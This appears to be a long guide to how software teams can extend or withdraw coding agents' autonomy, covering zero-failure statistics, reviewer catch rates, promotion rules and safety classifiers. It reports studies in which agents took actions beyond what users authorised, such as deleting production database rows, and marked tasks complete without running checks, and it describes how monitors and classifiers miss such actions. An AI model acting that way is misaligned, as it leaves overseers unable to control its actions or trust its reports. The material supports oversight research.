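If the team forgot to save the starting commit, it may be able to reconstruct the starting point from logs, though this is much more work than saving the commit. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the original files and software environment of real coding sessions from their logs, then repeated the recorded commands to see whether they gave the same results. Reviewers accepted 82.6% of the rebuilt workspaces.

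### Checking the reviewers

A second engineer can grade a random sample of first plans without seeing the first reviewer's verdict or the corrected version. Both reviewers need the same written criteria. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, had three people at Google judge 52 bug fixes, all of which passed the relevant test. When each person wrote their own criteria, they agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.31). Three new people who shared one set of criteria for each bug reached 0.66. The original three changed many of their verdicts when they switched to someone else's criteria. A team that rewrites its review checklist should therefore note the date in the record.

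Two reviewers can still agree because both missed the cache. Planting faults, as Anthropic did with permission prompts, shows how often reviewers miss something like that. It also lets the team correct the second of the four measures, using the catch rate and the share of sound plans in which reviewers wrongly report a serious fault:

true share of faulty plans = (reported share − wrong reports) / (catch rate − wrong reports)

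Suppose reviewers report a serious fault in 20% of plans, catch 60% of deliberately planted faults, and wrongly report a fault in 5% of sound plans. The true share of plans with a serious fault is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or about 27%. About one in seven of the plans that pass review still has a serious fault. If the catch rate later falls to 30% and the plans stay the same, the reported share drops from 20% to about 12%, which would look like an improvement in the agent without planted faults to measure the catch rate.

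The agent's own figures must exclude the planted plans. Escaped defects that started in a plan are a good source of realistic faults to plant, because each has already got past a reviewer. If the planted faults are easier to spot than real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high, and the estimated share of faulty plans will still be too low even after correction.

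## What a run of good plans can prove

If a team has kept such a record for 60 tasks and found no failures, the simplest estimate of the agent's failure rate is zero, but nobody believes the agent will never fail. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) describes a Canadian dispute over gas pipelines in which one side called the safety of a series of joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure at the site. A more useful question is how high the failure rate could be without making a clean record surprising.

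A run of good plans supports an estimated limit only on how often the failures the team counts occur. If the team counts serious faults in first plans, that limit doesn't apply to escaped defects in merged changes.

### The limit after no failures

Let p be the chance that the agent fails on a task. If p is the same for every task and the results are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 10% of the time would get through 30 tasks without a failure only about 4% of the time, so a team with 30 clean results has good reason to think that p is lower than 10%. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest value that remains:

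95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tasks without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A team that gives its agent 20 tasks a week can reach the 4.9% limit in three weeks, but the 0.1% limit takes nearly three years.

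"95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit. The limit also isn't an estimate of the failure rate. An agent that fails 1% of the time will complete 60 tasks without a failure more than half the time, so 60 clean results hardly distinguish it from an agent that fails 0.1% of the time.

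One failure in 60 tasks raises the limit from 4.9% to 7.7%. To bring it back to 4.9%, the team needs to reach 96 tasks in total without a second failure.

Before it sees the results, the team also has to decide when to start counting. An agent that fails on 5% of tasks has less than a 5% chance of getting through the next 60 without a failure. Over 300 tasks, though, it has about an even chance of producing a clean run of 60 somewhere. A team that looks back for its agent's best run will often find one like this and overrate the agent.

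### Starting from what the team already believes

The Bayesian version of the calculation does give a probability that the failure rate is below some limit. In exchange, the team has to say what it believed about p before it saw any results. It usually expresses this belief, the prior, as a Beta distribution with two parameters, a and b, which act like a failures and b successes that the team has already seen. After f failures and s successes, the distribution becomes Beta(a + f, b + s), and its average is the new estimate of the failure rate:

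estimated failure rate = (a + f) / (a + b + f + s)

A uniform prior, with a = b = 1, treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 60 clean results, the estimate is 1/62, or 1.6%, and there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 4.8%. This limit is almost the same as before, but it now depends on the prior. Few engineers would have thought a 90% failure rate as likely as a 1% one. A team that expects about one task in five to fail might use Beta(2, 8) instead. The same 60 results then give an estimate of 2.9% and a limit of 6.7%.

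Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used this kind of reasoning to show that a clean record is weak evidence of future success. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, there is only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. The result for tasks is nearly the same. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next m tasks all succeed after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 60 successes, the chance that the next 60 tasks all succeed is 61/121, or about 50%, so a team that stops checking at that point has about an even chance of at least one failure in the next 60.

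Most teams would struggle to justify a full prior. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only part of one. The assessor states a limited belief, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with it gives the most pessimistic answer. Suppose a team is 50% confident that its agent's failure rate is at most 1%, and wants to claim that the rate is at most 5%. The most pessimistic prior puts half the probability at exactly 1% and the other half just above 5%. An agent with a 1% failure rate completes 60 tasks without a failure 54.7% of the time, and one with a 5% rate does so 4.6% of the time. After 60 clean results, the team's confidence in its claim is therefore at least 0.547 / (0.547 + 0.046), or 92%. If the team had started only 20% confident, the same calculation would give just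 75%.

All these calculations assume that the team notices every failure, that the results are independent, and that past and future tasks have the same failure rate. Plan review usually violates all three assumptions to some extent.

### Allowing for what reviewers miss

Suppose an agent writes 100 plans, and 20 are faulty. The reviewer rejects 12 of the faulty plans and none of the sound ones. Of the 88 approved plans, 8 are faulty, or about 9%.

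Now suppose the agent's code fails after 5% of sound plans and 60% of faulty ones. On average, the 80 sound plans lead to 4 failures and the 8 faulty plans lead to 4.8, so 8.8 of the 88 approved plans, or 10%, end in failing code. If the agent had built all 100 plans without a review, 16% would have ended in failing code.

In this example, a team could approve 300 sound plans in a row, which would bring the upper limit on the rate of faulty plans down to 1%, and 5% of its changes would still fail because of bad code.

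Missed faults also raise the limit on the share of faulty plans. If a reviewer approves 60 plans in a row, the 4.9% limit applies to the share of plans that the reviewer would send back. To get a limit on the share that are faulty, the team has to divide 4.9% by the share of faulty plans that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 60% of them, the limit is about 8%. If the reviewer catches only 13%, which is about the share of faulty plans that participants distrusted in the experiment with everyday tasks, the limit is about 37%.

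### When related tasks count for less

A team may have 60 good plans without having tested its agent in 60 different ways. Suppose the tasks came in 12 groups of five, such as adding the same new field to five forms. If the agent understands how the forms work, it will probably get all five right, so the fifth success adds little to the first. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

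effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

In this formula, m is the number of tasks in each group, and r is the correlation between results in the same group, which is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if all five tasks always succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.5, the 60 tasks count as 60 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 20, independent tasks, and the upper limit rises from 4.9% to 13.9%.

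This is only a rough guide, because the formula describes the precision of an average, while the limit applies to a record with no failures. The team also has to get the correlation from another source, because results in which every task succeeded can't show whether failures tend to occur together.

There are good reasons to expect a coding agent's failures to cluster. Salako and Zhao list several causes of clustered failures in ordinary software. A program may receive a series of similar inputs that all trigger the same fault, or one failure may corrupt its internal state and make the next more likely. A coding agent that misunderstands a company's cache could get every task involving the cache wrong. If a team's first 60 tasks never touched the cache, the team would see no sign of the problem.

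Salako and Zhao also found that a record with no failures can justify less confidence than a record with a few. This can happen when the assessor doubts that the tests were independent. A few isolated failures suggest that each test could have gone either way, whereas an unbroken run of successes might mean that the tests kept checking the same thing.

### When the model changes

A new model may be better or worse than the old one at a particular team's work, so old results are weaker evidence after an update. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty with judging a new program by the record of earlier ones. The sample of earlier programs may be too small, and the new program may differ from them in an important way. They point out that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and teams don't seem to have one for coding agents either.

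A simple approach is to give old results less weight. If a team counts each of its 60 clean results as a quarter of a result, it has the equivalent of 15. With a uniform prior, the upper limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 17%, instead of 4.8%. The team would need 45 clean results with the new model to get back to 4.8%.

No study supports a weight of a quarter over, say, a half, which would give a limit of about 9%. The weight is the team's judgement of how well the old model's results predict the new one's, and it should depend on what changed. Replacing the planning model should probably lower the weight more than fixing how the tool displays a diff.

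Researchers who study self-driving cars have developed more careful methods for carrying evidence across a software change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes one of these as relying on the assumption that the change was an improvement. That assumption may be reasonable for a bug fix that engineers understand, but it is harder to justify for a coding agent when the team can't inspect what the vendor changed. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a fix can introduce a new fault, and that running the software for a long time seems to be the only way to become confident that it hasn't.

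If the 60 results came from related tasks and also from the old model, both adjustments apply. The results then count as roughly 20 × 0.25, or 5, and the limit with a uniform prior is 39%.

### When an average hides a weak task class

Suppose 54 of the 60 clean results were changes to forms and six were database migrations. The upper limit on the failure rate is 4.9% for all 60, but 39% for the migrations alone. An agent that fails on one migration in five will complete six in a row without a failure about a quarter of the time.

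The average also changes with the mix of work. If the agent fails on 2% of form changes and 20% of migrations, its overall failure rate is 3.8% when migrations are a tenth of its tasks. If the team is pleased with that figure and makes migrations half of the agent's tasks, the rate rises to 11%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

The work on self-driving cars shows how narrow a task class may have to be to avoid this. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the assessors consider only daytime decisions at city junctions with traffic lights, on dry roads, at 10 to 15 metres per second and with one version of the software. The equivalent for a coding agent might be small changes to existing forms in one codebase, with one planning model and one coding model.

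Narrow classes make the evidence more relevant, but each class has less of it. Showing that the failure rate in one class is below 10% takes 29 clean results, so 20 classes would take 580. A team that tests many classes will also be misled about some of them. If the agent really failed 10% of the time in all 20, about one class would still produce 29 clean results by luck.

### Rare failures that do great damage

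A failure rate counts a misaligned button and a leaked customer database as one failure each. To account for severity, a team can multiply the chance of each kind of failure by the loss it would cause, then add up the results to get the expected loss per change.

| Failure | Chance per change | Cost | Expected loss per change | Expected number in 60 changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosmetic fault | 5% | $100 | $5 | 3 |
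| Outage | 0.2% | $20,000 | $40 | 0.12 |
| Leak of customer data | 0.01% | $2,000,000 | $200 | 0.006 |

The leak accounts for more than 80% of the expected loss of $245. After 60 changes, the team will most likely have seen a few cosmetic faults, and there is an 88% chance it will have seen neither an outage nor a leak. If it estimated its losses from its own record, it would probably get about $5 per change.

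To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a leak is below one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 changes without a leak. At 20 changes a week, that would take nearly 29 years.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) did the same calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

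That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record and gives only an upper limit. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, because an estimate that precise needs about 96 deaths. By the same formula, a team would need about 1,900 changes to measure a 5% defect rate to within 20% (between 4% and 6%).

Aircraft have even stricter requirements. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. A company that sells API keys doesn't need that level of reliability, but it faces the same problem with any failure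 that is unlikely to occur even once in the changes it can observe.

Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't solve this, because frequent faults appear first and so early fixes help much more than later ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A team that improves its agent's instructions after every mistake will probably remove the common mistakes quickly but may never see some of the worst ones.

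A team might instead estimate its failure rate by multiplying the miss rates of several checks, but this is valid only if the checks miss faults independently. Suppose plan review misses 40% of serious faults, tests miss 20% and code review misses 25%. Multiplying these gives 2%, but if the checks tend to miss the same faults, as many as 20% could get past all three.

Butler and Finelli discuss this mistake in systems that run several versions of a program and let them vote. In the best-known experiment they describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure in one version makes a failure in another more likely. This should apply to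 reviewers too. The missing cache in the API-key plan is hard for anyone to notice, whether they are reading the plan, writing the tests or reading the diff.

Replaying old tasks is a more promising way to get many trials. Butler and Finelli calculate that engineers could, in theory, measure even extremely low failure rates in a system that rarely handles inputs, if they could test it much faster than it normally runs. A coding agent fits this description fairly well, since a team can have it repeat a year of tasks in a few days on throwaway branches. However, someone or something has to judge every result, and Butler and Finelli warn that this can take much longer than running the test. The old tasks also include only problems the company has already had, and the model may have learned some of the solutions in training.

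When nobody can show that a failure is rare enough, engineers can make it less harmful. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the software's surroundings so that it doesn't have to be extremely reliable. For a coding agent, that could mean keeping customer data out of its reach, which would reduce the harm from a failure even if the team doesn't know how often the agent fails.

### Where a short record is enough

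Small samples are much more informative about failures that are frequent, minor and easy to reverse. In the driving example, Kalra and Paddock estimate that testing for ordinary crashes would take a few million miles, because crashes are so much more common than deaths.

A team can work out how much evidence it needs by comparing the cost of a plan review with the losses it prevents. Skipping the review makes financial sense if the failure rate without it is below this value:

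break-even failure rate = cost of a review / (cost of a failure × share of failures the review prevents)

Suppose a review takes 15 minutes, costs $25, and prevents half of all failures. If a mistake in a form field costs $200 to find and fix, the break-even rate is 25 / (200 × 0.5), or 25%. Eleven clean results would show with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is below 25%. Three failures in 60 tasks would also be good enough, since the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 12%. For a change to the rules on who can see customer data, where a mistake might cost $500,000, the break-even rate is 0.01%, and the team would again need about 30,000 clean results.

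Those results have to come from the agent's uncorrected plans. The cost of a failure also has to include any harm done before someone notices it. If a form silently drops customers' phone numbers for three months, reverting the code takes a minute but doesn't recover the numbers, so the mistake costs far more than $200.

Comparing expected losses also means counting a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $2 million as equal to a certain loss of $200. A large company might accept that, but a small one that would go bankrupt if it lost $2 million has reason to keep reviewing plans even when stopping would be cheaper on average.

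Eleven results are enough only if they come from the kind of work the agent will do without review. Members of a system safety mailing list discussed the same condition when Kalra and Paddock's report came out. Peter Bishop pointed out that, according to the report's graph, 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could show in a year that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that the cars would have to encounter the same conditions as human drivers, and just as often. Likewise, eleven good plans for adding text boxes are poor evidence of how well the agent will plan a field that takes card numbers.

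## How teams extend and withdraw autonomy

Even if a record justifies skipping plan review for changes to forms, the team still has to decide what the agent may do afterwards, how to notice if its work gets worse, and who can revoke the permission. A team can settle these points in advance with a promotion rule, which sets out the evidence it needs to extend or withdraw the agent's autonomy. Few teams seem to have one, and developers mostly decide for themselves when to stop checking.

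### How autonomy grows without a rule

Zup let developers switch to autonomous mode whenever they felt ready, with no automated check on that decision. It is stricter about changes to the agent itself. Pinto and colleagues report that new tools, prompts and guardrails go through automated checks as they move from development to staging to production. Zup logs every tool call and model response, so it could probably check whether the developers who switched had good reason to.

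Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found a similar pattern in millions of interactions with its agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

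That may well be right, but it doesn't show that the agent deserved the extra autonomy. Users can interrupt only when they notice a problem. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, since those who got poor results had a reason to stop using the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reprinted by The Greek Courier, cautions that some of the rise may come from people changing a setting they disliked, because Claude Code then asked for approval of every action by default.

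How much autonomy an agent gets also depends on who is using it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from close supervision (1) to independent work (5). Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and each developer's own way of treating particular activities. Many developers may therefore still supervise security work more closely than documentation, but they don't agree much on which activities deserve more autonomy. Two engineers on the same team could easily supervise the same kind of task very differently, so Wu and colleagues advise teams to agree on permissions.

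A team also can't assume that an engineer who reviews code carefully is equally careful about approving actions. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't compensate with more safeguards, and they tended to look less closely at the requests they still received.

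These are self-reports, and approving a familiar, harmless command without reading it closely can be reasonable. The sample may also be unusual, since the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, rushed and suspicious ones. But the results are a good reason not to leave promotion to each developer's judgement.

### What a promotion rule has to settle

A promotion rule has six parts. The example below is for the form changes discussed earlier, where a mistake costs about $200 to find and fix.

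| Part | Example for changes to forms |
| --- | --- |
| Task class | Changes to existing forms in one codebase, with no payment fields, no database migration, and named versions of the planning and coding models |
| Minimum evidence | 60 tasks in a row from an agreed start date, across at least 15 forms, with no more than three serious failures in code built from uncorrected plans |
| Permitted actions | Start editing without plan approval, and change form files and their tests on a separate branch; an engineer still reads the code and merges it |
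| Sampling after promotion | An engineer fully reviews the plan and code of one task in four, chosen at random |
| Triggers for demotion | Three serious failures in the last 20 sampled tasks, any edit outside the permitted files, or any change of model |
| Who decides | The engineer responsible for the forms and one colleague promote; anyone on the team can demote |

The example removes only plan review. If the team dropped code review at the same time, a fault in the plan could reach customers before anyone had a chance to see it. The team also wouldn't learn from the first stage of promotion how often the agent's unreviewed plans lead to code that an engineer has to correct, and it needs that information to decide whether to drop code review too.

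GitLab (2026), which sells a platform for building and releasing software, recommends the same gradual approach. Its ladder has four stages, from a person approving every step to work that no person touches. Teams move up one stage at a time, and only with evidence from the stage below. GitLab also tells teams to set a success threshold before they extend autonomy and to make a named person accountable for each workflow. It considers it a good sign when an agent stops more often to ask for help. A rule that counted those questions as failures would penalise behaviour the team wants. The guidance comes from a post promoting GitLab's own playbook, and the post includes neither a recommended threshold nor results from teams that have used the ladder.

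Demoting an agent should be easier than promoting it, because wrongly demoting a good agent only wastes some time on plan reviews, while wrongly promoting a bad one gives the team faulty code. So it makes sense to require two people to approve a promotion and to let one person, or an automatic trigger, reverse it.

Sampling is a slow way to notice that an agent has got worse. If the team samples one in four of its 20 weekly form tasks, it needs four weeks to collect 20 samples. An agent that fails on 25% of tasks would reach the limit of three failures in about 91% of these sets, but by then it would have completed 80 tasks and failed on about 20. An agent that fails on 5% would also reach the limit in about 8% of sets, so lowering the limit to two would cause many more false alarms. A four-week delay is tolerable for minor mistakes that an engineer may still catch in the code. For anything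 more serious, the team should sample more tasks or keep the review.

The other triggers work faster, but they depend on good records. A team can't demote an agent for running a forbidden command if nobody sees the command, and only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited agents' actions.

### One rule from promotion to demotion

Suppose the team gives its agent 60 form tasks over three weeks. Reviewers approve 51 of the first plans unchanged and send nine back. The team also has the agent build those nine plans as first written, on throwaway branches, and two produce serious faults. One of the 51 approved plans also produces a serious fault. With three failures in 60 tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate is well below the 25% break-even rate for form changes. The team waits 30 days for escaped defects, finds none, and promotes the agent.

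Two months later, the vendor replaces the coding model. Under the rule, the agent goes back to plan approval the same day, even though nothing has gone wrong. Some evidence supports this precaution. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study of about 7,500 runs, changing the model inside the same tool changed the rate of actions beyond the request by up to 15.9 percentage points, according to Playtech's Romanian report *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*. In the same study, removing one sentence that required the user's consent raised Claude Code's rate from 0% to 17.1%, so a team should consider treating a major change to its instructions like a change of model.

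The trigger works only if the team knows the model has changed, so it has to pin the model version in its settings or check the version recorded for each task.

To avoid waiting another three weeks, the team picks 30 old form tasks at random and has the new model redo them on throwaway branches. Two fail, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 20%. That is below 25%, so the team promotes the agent again without relying on the old model's record. For the first four weeks, the team samples half of the tasks instead of a quarter.

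Six weeks after the second promotion, a reviewer finds the third serious failure in the last 20 sampled tasks. All three involve dates, which the agent has stored in the server's time zone instead of the customer's. The team demotes the agent on all form tasks because the reviewers don't yet know how widespread the problem is.

Demoting the agent prevents new failures but doesn't fix earlier ones. The last 20 samples cover three weeks, during which the agent also completed 40 form changes that went through only ordinary code review. An engineer checks the ones that involve dates and finds two more with the same fault, both already merged.

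The team might now split the class so that the agent regains its autonomy for forms without dates. That is reasonable, but the team shouldn't move the three failures into a new "date" class and treat the rest of the record as clean, because any record looks better when the class is redrawn to exclude its failures. The narrower class should get a new count that includes only tasks done after the team defined it.

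### An agent that learns when to ask

Hedwig, a prototype from the University of Washington, automates part of this process by learning from a developer's decisions. Shukla, Feng and Wang (*Hedwig*, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents before building the prototype. More than half wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and few wanted to approve everything.

When the agent proposes an action, Hedwig first checks it against hard constraints, such as a ban on editing the production settings folder. If none applies, a small statistical model scores the action using 13 features. These include the size of the edit, how much other code it could affect, whether it touches security-related files, whether earlier changes failed their tests, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. The language model's stated confidence also counts. In the published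 demonstration, the score led to one of three outcomes.

| Score | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Above 0.90 | The action goes ahead silently and appears only in the summary at the end of the session |
| 0.20 to 0.90 | The action goes ahead, but Hedwig flags it for the developer to inspect later |
| Below 0.20 | Hedwig stops and asks the developer |

After each decision, Hedwig adjusts the weights it gives to the features. Three denials on a file that defines an API increase scrutiny there, while five approvals on a file of utility functions reduce it. However, five clean results can't rule out a failure rate as high as 45%. Hedwig also stores the developer's corrections to plans as short notes and adds the relevant ones to later prompts, so the agent can avoid repeating a design the developer has rejected.

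If the developer has approved at least 90% of actions, Hedwig stops asking for approval of plans it classifies as low-risk. It still asks when a plan touches security-related files or files where the agent has earned little trust. The developer can also withdraw trust from one topic, such as API changes, without erasing everything else Hedwig has learned.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. They wrote 20 past decisions for each and trained Hedwig on them three times. Hedwig then completed two small tasks, making 11 edits in total. Another language model judged which edits each developer would have wanted to see. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked about six edits, including all four that the judge considered necessary. Claude Code, with the same preferences written in its instruction file, asked about only two of those four.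 For the permissive developer, the judge considered no questions necessary, but Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none.

The test ran each system once on routine work, with no real developers, so it shows only that the mechanism can respond to different histories. The cautious developer refused API and database changes, but according to the paper's explanation of its figures, training on those refusals shifted the weight for risky kinds of change towards automatic approval. Either the explanation has the sign backwards, or Hedwig learned the opposite of what the developer wanted.

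Even if the learning worked perfectly, Hedwig would learn what developers approve, which may not be safe. A developer who approves everything without reading it will teach Hedwig to stop asking. Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands planted for them to find, so they would have taught Hedwig that such commands were acceptable.

The agent may also influence the decisions that Hedwig learns from. In a trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code on a statistical analysis, and 86% of the time they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts weren't necessarily wrong to follow the agent. But if engineers follow an agent's suggestions this often, their approvals will partly reflect the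 agent's preferences.

Mistakes of this kind would be hard to correct. Once Hedwig stops asking about a type of action, it has no new developer decisions about that action to learn from, so the problem will surface only if a test fails or the developer goes looking for it. A safer version would also learn from reverts, escaped defects and randomly sampled reviews. It would consider whether a change can be undone, which Hedwig doesn't yet do.

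### Levels tied to evidence of checking

In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026), two engineers at Intel, propose basing an agent's autonomy on whether its work has been checked. They describe a system that records what agents do and compares their claims to have finished with independent evidence, such as a test that ran after the last edit. They propose five levels of autonomy, each with its own requirements.

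| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files with a person's approval | An accurate record of which edits succeeded, and a report of unchecked work |
| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | A check behind every claim of completion, or a clear flag where there is none, and no leaked passwords or keys |
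| L3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | A trace of which version of each file passed between agents, and at least 95% of completion claims verified |
| L4 | Merge and release code within set limits | Signed records of where each change came from, independent tests of the results, and automatic demotion if performance falls |

An agent would earn a level of autonomy for one type of task at a time. It would lose that level automatically if a measure got worse, for instance because a new model left more work unchecked.

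Khan and Kumar K S haven't tested the levels. They built a prototype of the recording system and ran it on 45 sessions in which one developer used GitHub Copilot's agent. They estimate that 23.4% of episodes in which the agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit. Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing, only 42% had a check between the edit and when the agent marked the item complete, well below the 95% proposed for L3.

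Even 95% would mean less than it seems to, because the prototype detects that a check ran but not whether it passed. A failed test therefore counts as evidence that the work is finished. Khan and Kumar K S list this as the first thing to fix before anyone uses the system to grant L2. The levels also don't require good plans, so an agent could pass every test it wrote and still have built the wrong thing.

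### When the monitoring fails

Automatic demotion is only as reliable as the monitoring it depends on. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) examined a platform that a healthcare practice uses for scheduling, payroll and note-taking. The woman who ran the project had no formal training in software engineering. Coding agents wrote the software, and separate agents reviewed it.

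She kept three decisions for herself: whether to approve or revise a proposed approach before an agent implemented it, which lessons the agents would carry into later sessions, and whether to approve each release to production. She also kept production data out of the agents' reach. Her arrangement reverses the promotion in the form example, where an engineer stops reviewing plans and keeps reading code. It suited her because she couldn't assess the code but could judge a proposed approach and try the result on a private copy of the platform.

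She had much more trouble with things she couldn't see, such as whether the backups worked. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure. In the worst incident, a monitor wrongly flagged a long-running job as failed and disrupted the platform by repeatedly trying to repair it.

Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. Suppose a team expects 100 checks, but only 80 return a result and 76 pass. This method would give a pass rate of 95%, although only 76 of the 100 expected checks are known to have passed. If the team used this figure to decide whether to demote the agent, the agent could keep its autonomy because of a monitoring failure.

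This is a single case, based on two interviews and six months of project records, and it doesn't show whether the arrangement reduced defects. But a promotion rule can easily guard against the same failures. The team should count a missing result as a failure, and test each trigger by deliberately causing the problem it is supposed to detect. The operator similarly recreated particular failures to confirm that her tests caught them. It is also safer for a monitor to demote an agent than to attempt a repair, because a false alarm then leads only to some extra reviews.

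### Letting safeguards decide instead

Some engineers think an agent's record should matter less than what it could damage and what would catch its mistakes. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) argues that the right amount of autonomy depends on the task and the available verification. On this view, a new agent in a well-isolated environment might deserve more freedom than an experienced one with access to the customer database.

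Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy and analysed 175 answers. Reliability was the most common request, appearing in 66% of them. But 59% asked for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible, so that developers could limit what the agents do, see what they are doing, or undo it. One respondent would give an agent broad freedom if it could hardly cause "a large, silent failure".

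The best argument for relying on safeguards is that teams don't have to predict how the agent will behave. An agent with no access to customer data can't leak it, whichever model the vendor has installed, whereas no team's record is long enough to rule out a rare leak. Their weakness is that somebody has to anticipate a harm to block it.

Claude Code's auto mode applies this idea to individual actions. It has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since August 14, 2026, and it doesn't depend on how well the agent has performed for a particular team. The classifier, the second model that checks the agent's commands, judges each action quickly and examines it more carefully only if it looks suspicious. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent loses some autonomy and Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

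Anthropic's evidence for auto mode is encouraging but has gaps. In the experiment with planted commands, the classifier blocked 89% of them, far more than the human testers did. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It found seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

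Both percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged for review, so they aren't rates for ordinary use. If the system flagged more minor problems in auto mode, the share of serious ones would fall even if auto mode were no safer. Users chose their own mode at the time, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing less dangerous work. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic had a product to promote. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but a randomized trial would be much better evidence.

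Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports less favourable results from an earlier test. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, though it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. A team makes a similar mistake when it treats approval of past plans as permission for the next one.

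### What automatic checks leave unexamined

The classifier looks for dangerous or unauthorised actions, but an agent can build a bad design without taking any. Suppose an agent builds the first version of the API-key plan in auto mode. It edits the key-checking code to reject any key with no expiry date. The classifier doesn't examine this change because it is an ordinary edit inside the project. The agent then runs its two tests, which are harmless commands, and both pass. When the team releases the change, every existing customer loses access.

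The same is true of a missing cache check, a duplicated function or a misunderstood request. Anthropic allows edits inside the project because people can review them later in the version history. That is reasonable as long as somebody reads the code. If the team also stops reading it because of a good record, nobody checks the design.

So a team shouldn't treat auto mode as a replacement for plan review. For the form changes, the team can restrict the agent's access and turn on automatic checks from the first day, regardless of the record, and use the record only to decide whether an engineer needs to read the plan. Where a mistake could do serious damage, these controls and plan review may not be enough. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still recommended that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

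## Why a record made under review may not hold without it

A promotion rule works only if an agent does about as well after promotion as it did before. That may not happen, even if the team recorded every failure and the vendor never changed the model. The agent may get harder work, lose help from engineers that the record didn't show, or behave differently when nobody reads its plans. It may also do damage through actions that no plan would have mentioned.

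### Promoted agents get longer tasks

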